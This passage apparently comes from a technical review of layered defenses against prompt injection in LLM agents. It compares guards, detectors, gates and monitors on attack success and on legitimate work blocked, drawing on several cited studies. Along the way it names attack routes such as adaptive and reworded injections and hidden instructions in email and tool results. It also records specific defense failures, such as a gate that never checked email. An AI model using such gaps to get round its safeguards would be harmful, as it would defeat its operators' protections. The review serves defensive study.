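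Giving a guard more context does not always keep it from blocking legitimate work. Policy-Guard read the full policy and conversation, but its checklist seems to have made it stricter. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues removed the checklist in a test with Claude Opus 4.8, the share of state-changing calls the guard blocked on legitimate tasks fell from 18.4% to 7.5%. The agent's success on legitimate work, averaged over attack scenarios, rose only from 84.8% to 86.9%, still below the 92.6% without a guard. Many of the blocks that disappeared had probably been harmless delays, in which the guard required a step such as explicit confirmation and then allowed the call.

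The amount of legitimate work lost therefore depends as much on what happens after a block as on how often blocks occur. The 175 calls that Policy-Guard delayed eventually went ahead, but nearly every run containing a call it never approved failed. More false alarms are tolerable from a layer that reports the problem to the agent and approves the call once the agent has fixed it than from one that ends the run.

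Using a smaller model to save money may also make a defense block more legitimate work, even when the enforcement itself follows fixed rules. AC4A enforces its policy strictly, but a model has to write that policy first. When Sharma and colleagues replaced Sonnet 5 with Haiku 4.5 in that role, AC4A's refusals rose from 30.9% to 38.1% of entitled calls, and the drop in task completion it caused grew from 35.1 to 46.4 points. Permission Assistant's refusals rose from 8.8% to 20.9% with the same change.

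### Time, tokens and upkeep

Layers that don't call a model add very little computation. For layers that do, the extra tokens add up. In *The Price of Safety*, the detector added 1.5% and the reranker 3.0%, for a total of 4.5%. Those percentages are low because each check read only a single turn or a single memory. A judge that rereads the whole conversation before every action uses many more tokens on long tasks. If each action adds the same amount of text, L, then checking N actions means reading L × N(N + 1)/2 in total. That is 210L for 20 actions and 820L for 40, so doubling the task's length nearly quadruples the reading. Caching the repeated text can reduce the price, but the price still grows roughly with the square of the number of actions.

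Delay depends on how the developer arranges the layers. Three judges that each take half a second add 30 seconds to a 20-action task if they run one after another, but only 10 if they run side by side. Running them side byside uses more compute when the first judge blocks an action, however, because the second and third run anyway.

False alarms also increase computation when agents retry. On the same legitimate tasks, the agents in *TACT-Bench* proposed 1,318 state-changing calls under Policy-Guard and 1,077 under Tool-Guard. Both the agent and the judge used tokens and time on each extra call.

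Upkeep is harder to measure, and the layers that take the least compute to run need the most of it. Tool-Guard needs no model, but programmers have to write its checks from the shop's policy and revise them whenever the policy or the tools change. Until they do, outdated rules will block calls that have become legitimate. Probes that read a model's activations need retraining for each new model. Layers built on a hosted model can also change without the developer doing anything. *The Price of Safety* reports that rerunning old code on one conversation stored 225 memories instead of the original 282, and attributes the difference to a change in the provider's model.

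Any layer that calls a model can fail to get an answer, so the developer has to decide whether to allow or block the action when that happens. Policy-Guard allowed it, which happened 22 times with one of the six agents. Blocking is safer, but it turns every outage into a false alarm. If five independent services each fail on one call in 1,000, a stack that blocks on failure will wrongly stop about 0.5% of actions and interrupt nearly one in ten 20-action tasks, even if every answer the services return is correct.

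## Whether to keep a layer for attacks not yet seen

The best argument for keeping every layer is that developers can test only against existing attacks when they decide which layers to remove, but the remaining layers will have to stop new ones. This worry is realistic, since Alotaibi and Ahmed's guard model stopped nearly everything from one attacker and very little from another.

### How a configuration comes to fit its test

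Luck can make a subset look better than it is. Suppose a developer tests 20 configurations on 100 attacks, and each configuration's true rate of letting attacks through is 5%. Each has about a 3.7% chance of letting through at most one attack in the test. If the 20 results were independent, there would be a 53% chance that at least one configuration did this well, and the developer would probably pick it. The real chance is lower because configurations that share layers and face the same attacks are not independent, but the chosen configuration's score will still tend to be too good. The developer can correct for this by choosing the configuration on half of the attacks and measuring it on the other half.

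Holding out half of a test doesn't help if the whole test contains the wrong attacks, because both halves come from the same source. A developer can better simulate a new attack by leaving out an entire family of attacks. For example, they could choose a subset of defenses using only attacks hidden in email, then test it on attacks hidden in tool descriptions. If the subset does much worse there than the full stack, trimming has removed something useful. This is still only a simulation, since somebody already knew about the family that was left out.

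Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that published defenses with near-zero reported attack success have often failed against adaptive attackers. Layered pipelines have failed too, including the stack of model-based defenses in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*.

Test scores are weak grounds for dropping a layer, because the attackers in most tests weren't trying to beat the rest of the stack. They are equally weak grounds for trusting one more layer of the same kind. A third detector may have an excellent score on a fixed test, but so did defenses that later failed, and wording that fools two detectors may well fool the third. The chance that a layer might help one day isn't enough reason to keep it, because the same is true of any defense. A better reason would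 be some basis for expecting the layer to stop attacks that the others miss.

### Two stacks that both reached zero

Yin (2026), in *The Same Zero*, looks for such grounds by sorting defenses according to what their verdicts rest on.

| Level | What the verdict rests on | Example | How Yin expects it to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | A model's own judgment that something is safe | A prompt telling the agent to ignore injected instructions | The model goes along with the attack |
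| L1 | Rules written by a designer | A keyword filter | The attacker rewords the attack |
| L2 | Facts from outside the model, such as recorded events | A check on what a tool call actually did | Someone forges the records, or the harm lies where nobody checked |
| L3 | A mechanism that enforces one property by construction | CaMeL | The harm lies within what the mechanism allows |
| L4 | A proof covering a whole defined domain | Formal verification of a smart contract | The harm involves a property nobody encoded |
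| L5 | A guarantee against everything | None, since Yin considers it impossible | – |

Accuracy doesn't affect a defense's level. A judge that is nearly always right is still at L0 if its verdict depends only on a model's judgment. The guarantees at L3 and L4 hold only under the conditions the defense was designed for.

Yin then compared two stacks at "equal budget", meaning that each had two defenses. One stack combined a confirmation gate with a schema sandbox. The gate blocks any high-risk tool call unless the platform has recorded the user's confirmation, and a statement in the text that the user confirmed doesn't count. The schema sandbox checks the call's details against permitted recipients, patterns and ranges. The other stack combined a hardened system prompt with a keyword filter, which Yin describes as the intuitive low-cost default. Yin tested the agent, which ran on a DeepSeek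 model, in 20 legitimate scenarios and 30 malicious ones, each with 12 versions of the attack.

| Defenses running | Attack success | Runs in which the model proposed a high-risk call | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 49.2% | 20 of 20 |
| Confirmation gate | 0% | 49.7% | 20 of 20 |
| Schema sandbox | 6.7% | 49.4% | 20 of 20 |
| Gate and sandbox | 0% | 49.7% | 20 of 20 |
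| Hardened prompt | 0% | 21.9% | 0 of 20 |
| Keyword filter | 20.0% | 49.2% | 20 of 20 |
| Prompt and filter | 0% | 23.3% | 0 of 20 |

Both stacks stopped every attack, but one completed all the legitimate actions and the other completed none. Under the hardened prompt, the model still proposed high-risk calls in nearly a quarter of runs, but the calls had no effect because the model mostly left out details the tool needed. Yin argues that the prompt's success in stopping attacks therefore depends on how the model happens to behave, while the gate's depends on a record that the attacker can't write.

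In each stack, one layer produced the whole result. The gate alone did as well as the gate and sandbox together. Yin says the two aren't redundant because the gate controls whether an action may happen and the sandbox controls what the action may touch. This distinction makes sense as design, since a user who has confirmed one payment hasn't agreed to every possible recipient. But no tested attack got past the gate, so the experiment doesn't show that the sandbox adds anything. Attacks that begin with a confirmed action could have tested the sandbox, much as the suites aimed at COBRA's components tested those components.

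The comparison also leaves out the work of confirming actions. All 20 legitimate actions passed the gate, so each must either have had a recorded confirmation or not have needed one. In real use, people would have to give those confirmations, and they could approve the wrong thing.

As the attacks adapted over seven rounds, the keyword filter's failure rate rose from 20% to 83.3%, and the schema sandbox's rose from 6.7% to 30%. The gate and the hardened prompt both stayed at 0%. By the last round, the model behind the gate was proposing the attacker's call in 83.3% of cases, and the gate blocked it every time. Yin tried to break the hardened prompt and failed, so its predicted fragility has not yet been shown in this setting.

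### The same stacks on AgentDojo

Yin also ran the stacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with 576 runs for each defense.

| Defense | Attack success | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 86.6% |
| Gate and sandbox | 0.5% | 79.7% |
| Prompt hardening | 1.9% | 87.7% |
| Repeating the user's request | 3.5% | 85.9% |
| Marking untrusted text | 3.1% | 88.0% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 25.0% |

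Prompt hardening no longer stopped every attack, as Yin's argument predicts. But it no longer blocked legitimate work either, and the agent completed slightly more tasks than it did with no defense. Yin treats this as the same stack as before, although the label suggests that the keyword filter may not have run. Either way, the loss of all 20 legitimate actions seems specific to the first test rather than typical of prompt hardening. The security gap between the two stacks is small, at three successful attacks versus 11, with a two-sided p-value of 0.056.

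The gate and sandbox brought no measurable gain on AgentDojo's other three groups of tasks. On travel tasks, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time with these defenses and 4.6% without them. On the office and Slack tasks, attacks succeeded slightly more often with the defenses than without. Yin's explanation is that a fixed list of approved recipients works in banking because the payees are mostly known in advance. Even in banking, one user legitimately wanted to pay a new landlord whose account number was also the attacker's, so no list could both allow that payment and block the attack.

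All three attacks that succeeded in banking changed a password. The gate classed password changes as high-risk, but its rule checked only the recipient, and a password change has none. A similar mistake left the gate unable to check email. It looked for a field called "recipient", while AgentDojo's email tool uses "recipients", so it never blocked an email. A layer that never blocks anything may be broken, or there may have been no attacks for it to block.

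Fixed rules can cover unforeseen attacks only by blocking anything they don't list as allowed, which also blocks legitimate work nobody foresaw. Yin tried this on the travel tasks with a gate that refused any high-risk call it couldn't check. It stopped the one tool-based attack that had got past the original gate, but the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 54.6%. About 20 other attacks succeeded through the text the agent wrote, and no version of the gate clearly reduced them.

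Yin, the study's only author, devised the taxonomy of levels. Two language models that classified 22 defenses agreed on 20, which shows that models can apply the categories consistently but not that the categories are right. There were no outside human raters. Yin wrote down 16 predictions before looking at the outcomes and reports 12 of them. Of those, the ten about how defenses would behave held, though four were checked only against abstracts, and the two about a defense's level needed correcting. The taxonomy is useful for asking what a layer depends on, but developers can't yet use it to determine how much an idle L3 layer is worth.

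### Rules outside the model against an adaptive attacker

Narisetty and colleagues tested whether a defense enforced outside the model still works when the attacker adapts to it. They chose Progent and targeted its policy writer, the model that writes and updates its rules. The agent and the policy writer both ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups and ran the whole study three times.

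| Tasks | Attack success, no defense | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed under standard attack, without and with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% and 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% and 20.8% |
| Office workspace | 0% | 0% | 0% | 56.3% and 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% and 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did no better on average than the standard one. Narisetty and colleagues say this is consistent with the idea that fixed rules outside the model are harder to beat than detectors, but doesn't establish it. They tested one defense, one weak model and one family of handwritten attacks. The adaptive attack may also have been weak, because text written to reassure the policy writer may have been less likely to change the agent's behavior. They ran no automatically optimized attack, and none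 that used only tools the policy already allowed, which would be the natural way around a permission rule.

The banking tasks give the clearest support for Progent, because attack success fell by nine-tenths while the agent completed as many tasks as before. On the Slack tasks, the agent completed fewer than half as many as before, so attack success may have fallen partly because the agent did less of everything. The office tasks can't show whether Progent improves security, since no attack succeeded even without a defense. The three repetitions gave similar results, but they used the same few tasks, so they don't show how well the results would carry over to others. Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task.

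For a developer deciding what to keep, this is modest evidence for limits on actions and none at all for a second detector.

### When the model changes

An idle layer can become useful without any new attack if the developer replaces the model. Hossain, Nipu and colleagues recorded what stopped each attack on five models, first without their defense, ChannelGuard, and then with it. The table covers 90 attacks per model, all delivered through tool results or stored memory.

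| Agent's model | Stopped by the provider's filter | Stopped by the model | Succeeded | Stopped by ChannelGuard once it was on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 36 | 0 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 90 | 0 | 50 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 90 | 0 | 90 |

Four of the five undefended systems had an attack success rate of zero, but more than half of GPT-5's safe outcomes came from a filter that Microsoft's Azure cloud service ran around it. The researchers call protection that comes from a model or provider "borrowed", because the developer doesn't control it and may lose it by switching. For example, malicious instructions placed directly in the user's prompt succeeded 33% of the time on GPT-5 behind Azure's filter, but 80% on Qwen and 77% on Llama, which had no such filter. ChannelGuard reduced the rates to 3% on Qwen and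 10% on Llama.

On Llama, ChannelGuard stopped all 90 attacks in the table, but its marginal gain was zero because the model would have resisted every one without it. The check on stored memory was even more clearly idle on GPT-5, where it blocked none of 60 attempts across two kinds of memory attack because the provider's filter or the model stopped them. On Qwen it blocked all 60, five of which had succeeded without it. A developer who tested only on GPT-5 would have removed this check and lacked its protection after moving to Qwen.

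Five attacks out of 60 is a small number, and with only 30 questions for each kind of attack, most differences between models are uncertain. ChannelGuard also failed against reworded attacks on every model that faced them, so keeping it would help more when a developer changes models than when attackers change their wording. The results do support repeating the selection of layers whenever the model or provider changes.

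### Recent models with and without added safeguards

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) shows how much a layer's measured value depends on the attacker. Anthropic compared models with and without its injection probes, a kind of input detector, against Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. The tests covered 40 coding scenarios with 200 attempts each. Anthropic then repeated the comparison with a stronger version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The figures are for models with extended reasoning switched on.

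| Model | Older attacker, no probes | Older attacker, probes | Stronger attacker, no probes | Stronger attacker, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 2.42% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

On Opus 5, the probes lowered the attack success rate by about two percentage points against the older attacker and by 73 points against the stronger one. Both drops were about four-fifths of the original rate, but the older attacker rarely succeeded even without the probes. A developer who saw only the two-point drop might have removed them. On Sonnet 5, the probes cut the stronger attacker's success rate by less than a fifth, so the value of the same layer also varies between models.

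The probes didn't protect the agent from a persistent attacker. With them on, the stronger attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 and in all 40 on Opus 5. Anthropic considers this attacker stronger than those it expects in practice, because Gray Swan trained it on the test scenarios and allowed it 200 attempts at each.

The agent's other layers affected these results. When a classifier flags a request as possible hacking, Fable 5.1 passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Against the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64% of requests, including every one in which an attack succeeded. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself. The classifier may therefore have weakened the agent's resistance to injection, although the requests it flags may also contain the most effective attacks. On a fixed set of attacks, the two models were about equally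 safe.

Such figures go out of date quickly. Fable 5.2, which followed in November 2026, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If it also hands over fewer coding requests, the results for Fable 5.1 may not predict its results well.

When Anthropic combined the probes with its judge of tool calls in browser tests, attack success on Fable 5.1 fell from 2.64% to zero across 110 scenarios. But the attacks were fixed and had been developed against an older model. Anthropic reports no browser results for either layer alone, so a developer can't tell from this result whether both were necessary.

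### Active, logging or ready

A developer who doubts a layer can run it in logging mode or hold it ready instead of deleting it. An active layer can block actions, while a layer in logging mode checks the same traffic and only records what it would have blocked. A layer held ready is switched off but maintained so that the developer can turn it on quickly.

Logging avoids blocking legitimate work but still uses computation. It also lets a developer measure false alarms on the agent's real tasks. If a layer flags none of 4,000 legitimate actions, Wilson's method puts its false-alarm rate below about 0.1%, and a busy service might reach 4,000 actions in a day. It usually takes much longer to measure how many attacks the layer catches that the active layers miss. If one action in 100,000 is such an attack, the developer would wait for 100,000 actions, on average, to see one. The developer will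 therefore still need new test attacks to measure this benefit.

The logs show which actions a layer would have stopped, but not whether the agent would have found another way to finish the task. Someone also has to read the flagged cases to separate attacks from false alarms.

Anthropic uses monitoring of this kind on its own staff's traffic, and found that Fable 5.1 had worked around restrictions to reach a user's goal in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this after-the-fact monitoring separately from blocking measures such as sandboxes. The difference matters most when an action can't be undone. A developer who sees a log entry may be able to restore a deleted file from a backup, but can't recall tax documents the agent has already emailed to a stranger.

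Keeping a layer switched off but ready requires only maintenance, but it gives no protection until someone notices an attack, so it depends on another layer or a log to detect the attack. It can also stop working without anyone knowing. Yin's gate failed to check email even while it was running, and a layer that is switched off gets less scrutiny still. A developer who relies on one should regularly test it with known attacks, especially after changing a tool or a model.

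A limit that legitimate work rarely triggers can reasonably stay active even if it has never stopped an attack, because it causes little disruption and doesn't have to recognize the attack. A detector with many false alarms and no measured benefit is a better candidate for logging only, and the developer can make it active if it starts to flag attacks that the other defenses miss. The right choice can differ between models. In Anthropic's computer-use tests, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.07% of the time with or without the probes, but on Sonnet 5 without extended reasoning, the same probes cut the success rate from 4.86% to 1.04%.

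## Weighing blocked attacks against blocked work

A developer who knows how many attacks each configuration stops and how much legitimate work it blocks still has to decide how much blocked work to accept in exchange for stopping more attacks. The developer can combine both measures into a single score and pick the configuration that scores highest, or set a limit on one measure and optimize the other. For example, the developer could choose the configuration that stops the most attacks among those that block at most 2% of legitimate tasks.

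### One score or a fixed limit

A single score works well when losses are frequent, recoverable and easy to price. For example, a shop whose agent sometimes grants a refund it shouldn't and sometimes delays a valid one can measure both errors in money.

A combined score can mislead if one of its measures is flawed. Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, scored 48 combinations of safety prompts and response filters. Two attack success rates had a weight of 0.4 each. Delay and a stand-in for overblocking, the share of harmless prompts whose responses a classifier labeled harmful, had 0.1 each. But the filter used the same classifier and replaced such responses with refusals, so wrongly blocking a harmless response seems to have improved the score. Turning on one version of the filter cut that share from 42% to 22%. Abdulkadir chose the weights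 by hand and expects real deployments to use separate objectives or fixed limits.

A limit on lost work suits a developer who can't estimate the damage from an attack but knows roughly how much disruption users will accept before they turn the defense off. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a prompt filter built to meet explicit limits on false positives and delay, with the delay typically under 50 milliseconds. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) lets the operator of a maintenance agent choose the maximum share of a machine's normal sensor readings that the monitor may send to a person. Setting the threshold for a 5% limit requires histories from at least 19 machines. In tests on engine data, the monitor sent 2.7% of normal readings to a person. The limit is guaranteed only on average across machines, and only if new machines behave like those used to set the threshold.

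A false-alarm limit set on one kind of work may not hold on another. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, chose their guardrail's thresholds to keep false alarms within a set limit on one benchmark. With the same thresholds, the guardrail wrongly stopped 3.7% of safe runs on that benchmark and 29.4% on AgentDojo.

The choice of method also depends on who bears each kind of loss. Users lose time to wrong blocks and approval prompts. Either users or the developer can bear the computing costs, and Anthropic recently stopped charging Claude Code users on most of its subscription plans for the judge's extra tokens. A successful attack may harm outsiders, such as customers whose records the agent can read, and they gain nothing when the agent works faster. A single score lets the developer put those customers at more risk to make the agent more convenient for users. A strict limit on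 risk prevents this, so it is fairer when outsiders bear the harm.

### The trade-off weight in Gandalf the Red

Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025), in *Gandalf the Red*, give the single score a formula, which they call developer utility:

developer utility = (1 − λ) × security + λ × user utility

Security is the share of attackers who never succeed, and user utility is the share of legitimate sessions that run without a block. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much user utility counts relative to security. The best defense blocks everything when λ is 0, because only security counts, and blocks nothing when λ is 1, because only user utility counts.

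The attacks came from Gandalf, an online game in which players try to make a chatbot reveal a password. In late 2024, the researchers randomly varied the model, the chatbot's task and the order of the defenses, and collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players. Besides a short instruction to keep the password secret, they tested three defenses:

- a substring check, which blocks messages or replies containing certain text
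- an LLM checker, which asks the same model whether the exchange is malicious
- a strong prompt, with longer instructions about what the chatbot may reveal

To see which attacks each defense caught, the researchers sent the last prompt of each session to all three, leaving out prompts that the short instruction alone had stopped. At least one defense blocked 87% of these attacks, but all three blocked only 14.5%, and each caught some that the other two missed. Results from the game also suggest that combining the defenses stops more attacks. Of the players who had beaten all three defenses separately, between 2.9% and 6.4%, depending on the chatbot's task, went on to beat them combined, though some of the others may have stopped playing.

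To test the effect on legitimate work, the researchers wrote 60 harmless prompts likely to trigger the defenses, such as a request for tips on protecting a password. The "any blocks" rule let 62% of them through, and the "all must block" rule let 99% through. Three yes-or-no verdicts can form eight patterns, so there are 2⁸, or 256, possible rules for turning them into a decision. The researchers searched all of these for the best rule at each weight.

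| Weight λ | Any blocks | All must block | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The "any blocks" rule is better than "all must block" until λ reaches about 0.66. No rule beats "any blocks" at λ = 0.25, but at 0.5 and 0.75 the best rule is between "any blocks" and "all must block".

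The best rule always scores at least as well as the other two in this comparison because the search includes them, and with only 60 harmless prompts, some of its lead may be due to chance. The rule printed for λ = 0.75 oddly blocks a message that only the strong prompt flags but allows it if the LLM checker flags it too. The printed list repeats one pattern, so it may contain an error. A developer can avoid such results by considering only the 20 of the 256 rules in which an extra flag never turns a block into an approval.

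Which legitimate prompts are tested matters at least as much as which rule is used. With GPT-4, the combined defense wrongly refused 26.3% of the tricky prompts but only 1.9% of 1,000 ordinary ones, so on ordinary work "any blocks" would be the better simple rule over a wider range of weights. Counting refusals also misses some of the damage, because GPT-4's answers under the strong prompt were typically about 15% shorter than without a defense. As Pfister and colleagues acknowledge, a password game is a narrow test, and its players attacked a chatbot directly instead of hiding instructions in an agent's email.

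### A break-even rule

The weight λ compares a share of attacks with a share of legitimate sessions, but an agent may handle thousands of legitimate tasks for every attack. A break-even rule takes this into account. A layer is worth adding when

attack share × extra attacks stopped × harm per success > benign share × extra work blocked × cost per blocked task

"Extra attacks stopped" and "extra work blocked" are the changes in the two rates. Any other overhead, such as tokens or reviewers' time, goes on the right-hand side.

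Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a month, of which 10 are attacks. Adding three more layers would cut the attack success rate from 2% to 1% but raise the share of legitimate tasks wrongly blocked from 3% to 9%. The added layers would stop about one more attack every ten months and block about 6,000 more legitimate tasks every month. The next table includes the result for 1,000 attacks a month.

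| | 10 attacks a month | 1,000 attacks a month |
|---|---|---|
| Extra attacks stopped per month | 0.1 | 10 |
| Extra legitimate tasks blocked per month | about 6,000 | about 5,900 |
| Blocked tasks per extra attack stopped | about 60,000 | about 600 |

With 10 attacks, the layers are worth adding only if one successful attack costs at least as much as about 60,000 blocked tasks. If a blocked task costs 50 cents of someone's time, that threshold is about $30,000 per successful attack. With 1,000 attacks, it is about $300.

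The first few layers are usually much easier to justify. If the existing layers had cut attack success from 30% to 2% while blocking 3% of legitimate tasks, they would have blocked about 1,070 legitimate tasks for each attack they stopped, even at 10 attacks a month.

The rule also gives a value for λ, because λ / (1 − λ) should equal the benign share times the harm per blocked task, divided by the attack share times the harm per successful attack. At 10 attacks a month, λ is about 0.14 if a successful attack does as much harm as 60,000 blocked tasks, but 0.94 if it does as much as 600, so a developer who picks λ by feel could easily be far off.

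How many extra attacks a layer stops depends on what it replaces. Claude Code's judge misses 17% of real cases of overstepping. Anthropic considers it a substantial improvement for people who had turned off permission checks, but arguably a step backward for those who review every action carefully.

### Unknown attack rates and irreversible harm

Few developers know how often attackers target their agent, but they can use the rule to calculate how many attacks would justify the layers. Judging whether they face more or fewer attacks than that is easier than estimating the actual number. If a successful attack costs $50,000 and a blocked task costs $2, the three layers in the example pay for themselves above about 24 attacks a month.

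If the attack rate is uncertain, the developer should use its probability-weighted average, because the expected loss is proportional to the number of attacks. A 90% chance of 10 attacks a month and a 10% chance of 1,000 give an average of 109, which lowers the break-even point from 60,000 blocked tasks at 10 attacks a month to about 5,500. Most of that average comes from the unlikely case of 1,000 attacks, so a few quiet months are weak grounds for assuming 10. The rate may also rise after a successful attack, if the attacker returns or tells others.

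The break-even rule treats one loss of $1 million the same as a hundred losses of $10,000. This is wrong if the single large loss would bankrupt the company, or if money can't repair the harm. In those cases, a strict limit on risk may be better. If there are 10 independent attacks a month and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 91%. The three extra layers lower this to 70%. If the developer requires it to stay below 5%, neither stack is acceptable, no matter how much work each one blocks.

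Meeting that limit would require that fewer than 0.043% of attacks succeed. Showing this by Wilson's method would take about 9,000 test attacks with no successes, and the tests would have to resemble the real attacks. Removing the dangerous capability will often be easier than showing that a set of detectors meets the limit.

*Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) proposes tuning a judge's system prompt while keeping a statistically certified upper limit on the attacks it misses. Such certificates generally assume that future cases resemble the ones used for calibration. That assumption is often reasonable for legitimate work, which *ConfGuard*'s limit covers, but attackers can deliberately send inputs unlike the calibration cases.

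Anthropic designed Claude Code's judge never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Users who want to send them must leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. Anthropic also advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, although approval fatigue makes such review unreliable when prompts are frequent.

### Configurations that lose on both counts

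Security and utility don't need to be weighed against each other when one configuration dominates another, meaning it is at least as good on both and better on one. No weight or break-even figure can justify the dominated configuration unless it has some other advantage, such as speed. Lin and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5.1 on 48 unsafe and 52 harmless cases, with one guardrail at a time.

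| Guardrail | Safe outcomes in the 48 unsafe cases | Successful outcomes in the 52 harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 49 |
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 15 | 47 |
| SafePred | 20 | 35 |
| GuardAgent | 24 | 40 |
| PolicyGuard | 24 | 42 |
| TRACES | 27 | 47 |
| TS-Guard | 32 | 47 |
| DreamGuard | 35 | 47 |

No other guardrail beat DreamGuard at stopping attacks or at letting harmless tasks through, so the choice is between DreamGuard and no defense. Compared with no defense, DreamGuard made 26 more of the unsafe cases safe and blocked two more of the harmless ones. At one attack per 10,000 tasks, it would be worth running if a successful attack did more harm than about 710 blocked tasks.

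The sample is small, and the comparison comes from DreamGuard's own developers. DreamGuard beat TS-Guard by only three unsafe cases, a lead that another sample could reverse. Its lead over SafePred, of 15 unsafe cases and 12 harmless ones, is harder to attribute to chance.

A dominated guardrail can still be useful as an added layer. PolicyGuard is a poor choice by itself. It might stop some of the 13 unsafe cases that DreamGuard missed, but Lin and colleagues report no results for combined guardrails. Using no defense can also be a dominated option. *Heads of Security* reports that two methods of training GPT-OSS-20B to resist injections each produced a model that dominated the untrained one.

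### Searching stage by stage

With many layers, nobody can test every configuration to find the ones that nothing dominates. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, narrowed the search in four steps, using jailbreaks of chat models rather than attacks on agents:

1. They tested 19 attacks on undefended models and kept five that represent different types.
2. They sorted 15 defenses into guards that check the prompt, changes to the prompt, and guards that check the response. Within each group, they measured how combinations affected the quality of ordinary answers, and kept up to four of each size.
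3. They ran the 33 remaining configurations against the five attacks and picked favorites in each group for security, answer quality and memory use.
4. They combined favorites from different groups, kept those with the best answer quality, and tested them against the same attacks.

Testing every way of combining the 33 configurations across groups would have meant 1,637 stacks. The search ended with three recommendations.

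| Priority | Defenses | Cut in attack success | Change in answer quality | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Two prompt guards, a safety reminder, three response guards | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 s |
| Answer quality | Two prompt guards, two response guards | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 s |
| Memory | Two prompt guards | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

The six-layer stack leaves about half as many successful attacks as the four-layer one, but it lowers answer quality modestly and increases delay by more. On security and answer quality alone, both dominate the two-layer stack, which is on the list because its models are about a fifth the size of the four-layer stack's.

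The ranking also depends on how the developer measures lost work. On two newer models, Luo and Han counted refusals of 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. The two-layer stack refused 1.2% of them. The other two refused 7% to 8% but still did better on answer quality.

A fixed limit on quality loss can also lead to a poor choice. Among the prompt guards, a model with 20 billion parameters cut attack success by 70.1% and answer quality by 6.7%. Adding a second, tiny guard raised these reductions to 82.3% and 7.0%. A developer who allowed a quality loss of at most 6.8% would have to choose the single guard, giving up a further 12-point reduction in attack success to save 0.3 points of quality. It is therefore worth checking configurations just outside the limit before choosing one inside it.

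A staged search can miss the best stack. Luo and Han dropped combinations for poor answer quality before measuring their security. They point out that defenses from different stages may interact, so two configurations that look weak separately could work well together. Because they chose the attacks using undefended models, they may have left out attacks aimed at particular defenses.

### Review instead of blocking

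A defense layer can send a suspicious action to a reviewer instead of blocking it, which can change which configuration is best. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation*, Shavit (2026) had a model write a plan from the user's request before the agent read anything untrusted. Ordinary code then checked each tool call against the plan, blocking calls to tools outside the plan or in the wrong order and flagging calls with unexpected arguments, such as an unknown recipient. The table shows results for 76 AgentDojo tasks, where "lookups exempt" means that the agent could read the user's own data without a check.

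| Checks running | Attack success | Tasks completed if flags block | Tasks completed if flags go to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | 67.1% | 67.1% |
| Tools | 9.6% | 60.1% | 60.1% |
| Tools and arguments, lookups exempt | 4.3% | 48.7% | 61.4% |
| Tools, arguments and order | 2.0% | 41.7% | 49.1% |

If flagged calls are blocked, checking both tools and their arguments stops more attacks than checking tools alone, but it lowers task completion by 11 percentage points. If flagged calls go to review instead, the combined check dominates the tools-only check. Part of that advantage comes from exempting lookups, which would also help the tools-only check.

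The figures for review assume that the reviewer approves every legitimate call and rejects every attack. At least one legitimate task in six would need a review. If the reviewer caught only 13.6% of attacks, as the testers in Anthropic's study did, attack success would be about 8.9% instead of 4.3%, and checking arguments would have almost no benefit.

Shavit also tried a model as the reviewer, giving it the request, the plan and the calls, but no tool results. With lookups exempt and no check on order, the model approved seven of 28 flagged legitimate calls and none of 226 flagged harmful ones, typically taking 3.6 seconds per call. The share of legitimate tasks with a flagged call fell from 27.6% to 21.1%. No attacker tried to persuade the reviewer, although one could do so through text in a call's arguments.

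All these results come from replaying old logs of GPT-4o. The method assumes that flagging an attack stops it and that blocking a call makes the task fail, but a real agent might find another way to complete either. In real runs on the same tasks, AgentDojo's simple tool filter let through 6.5% of attacks without reducing the number of completed tasks, and Shavit doesn't claim to beat it. A pilot with GPT-5.2 was inconclusive because none of the 20 attacks succeeded, even without a defense.

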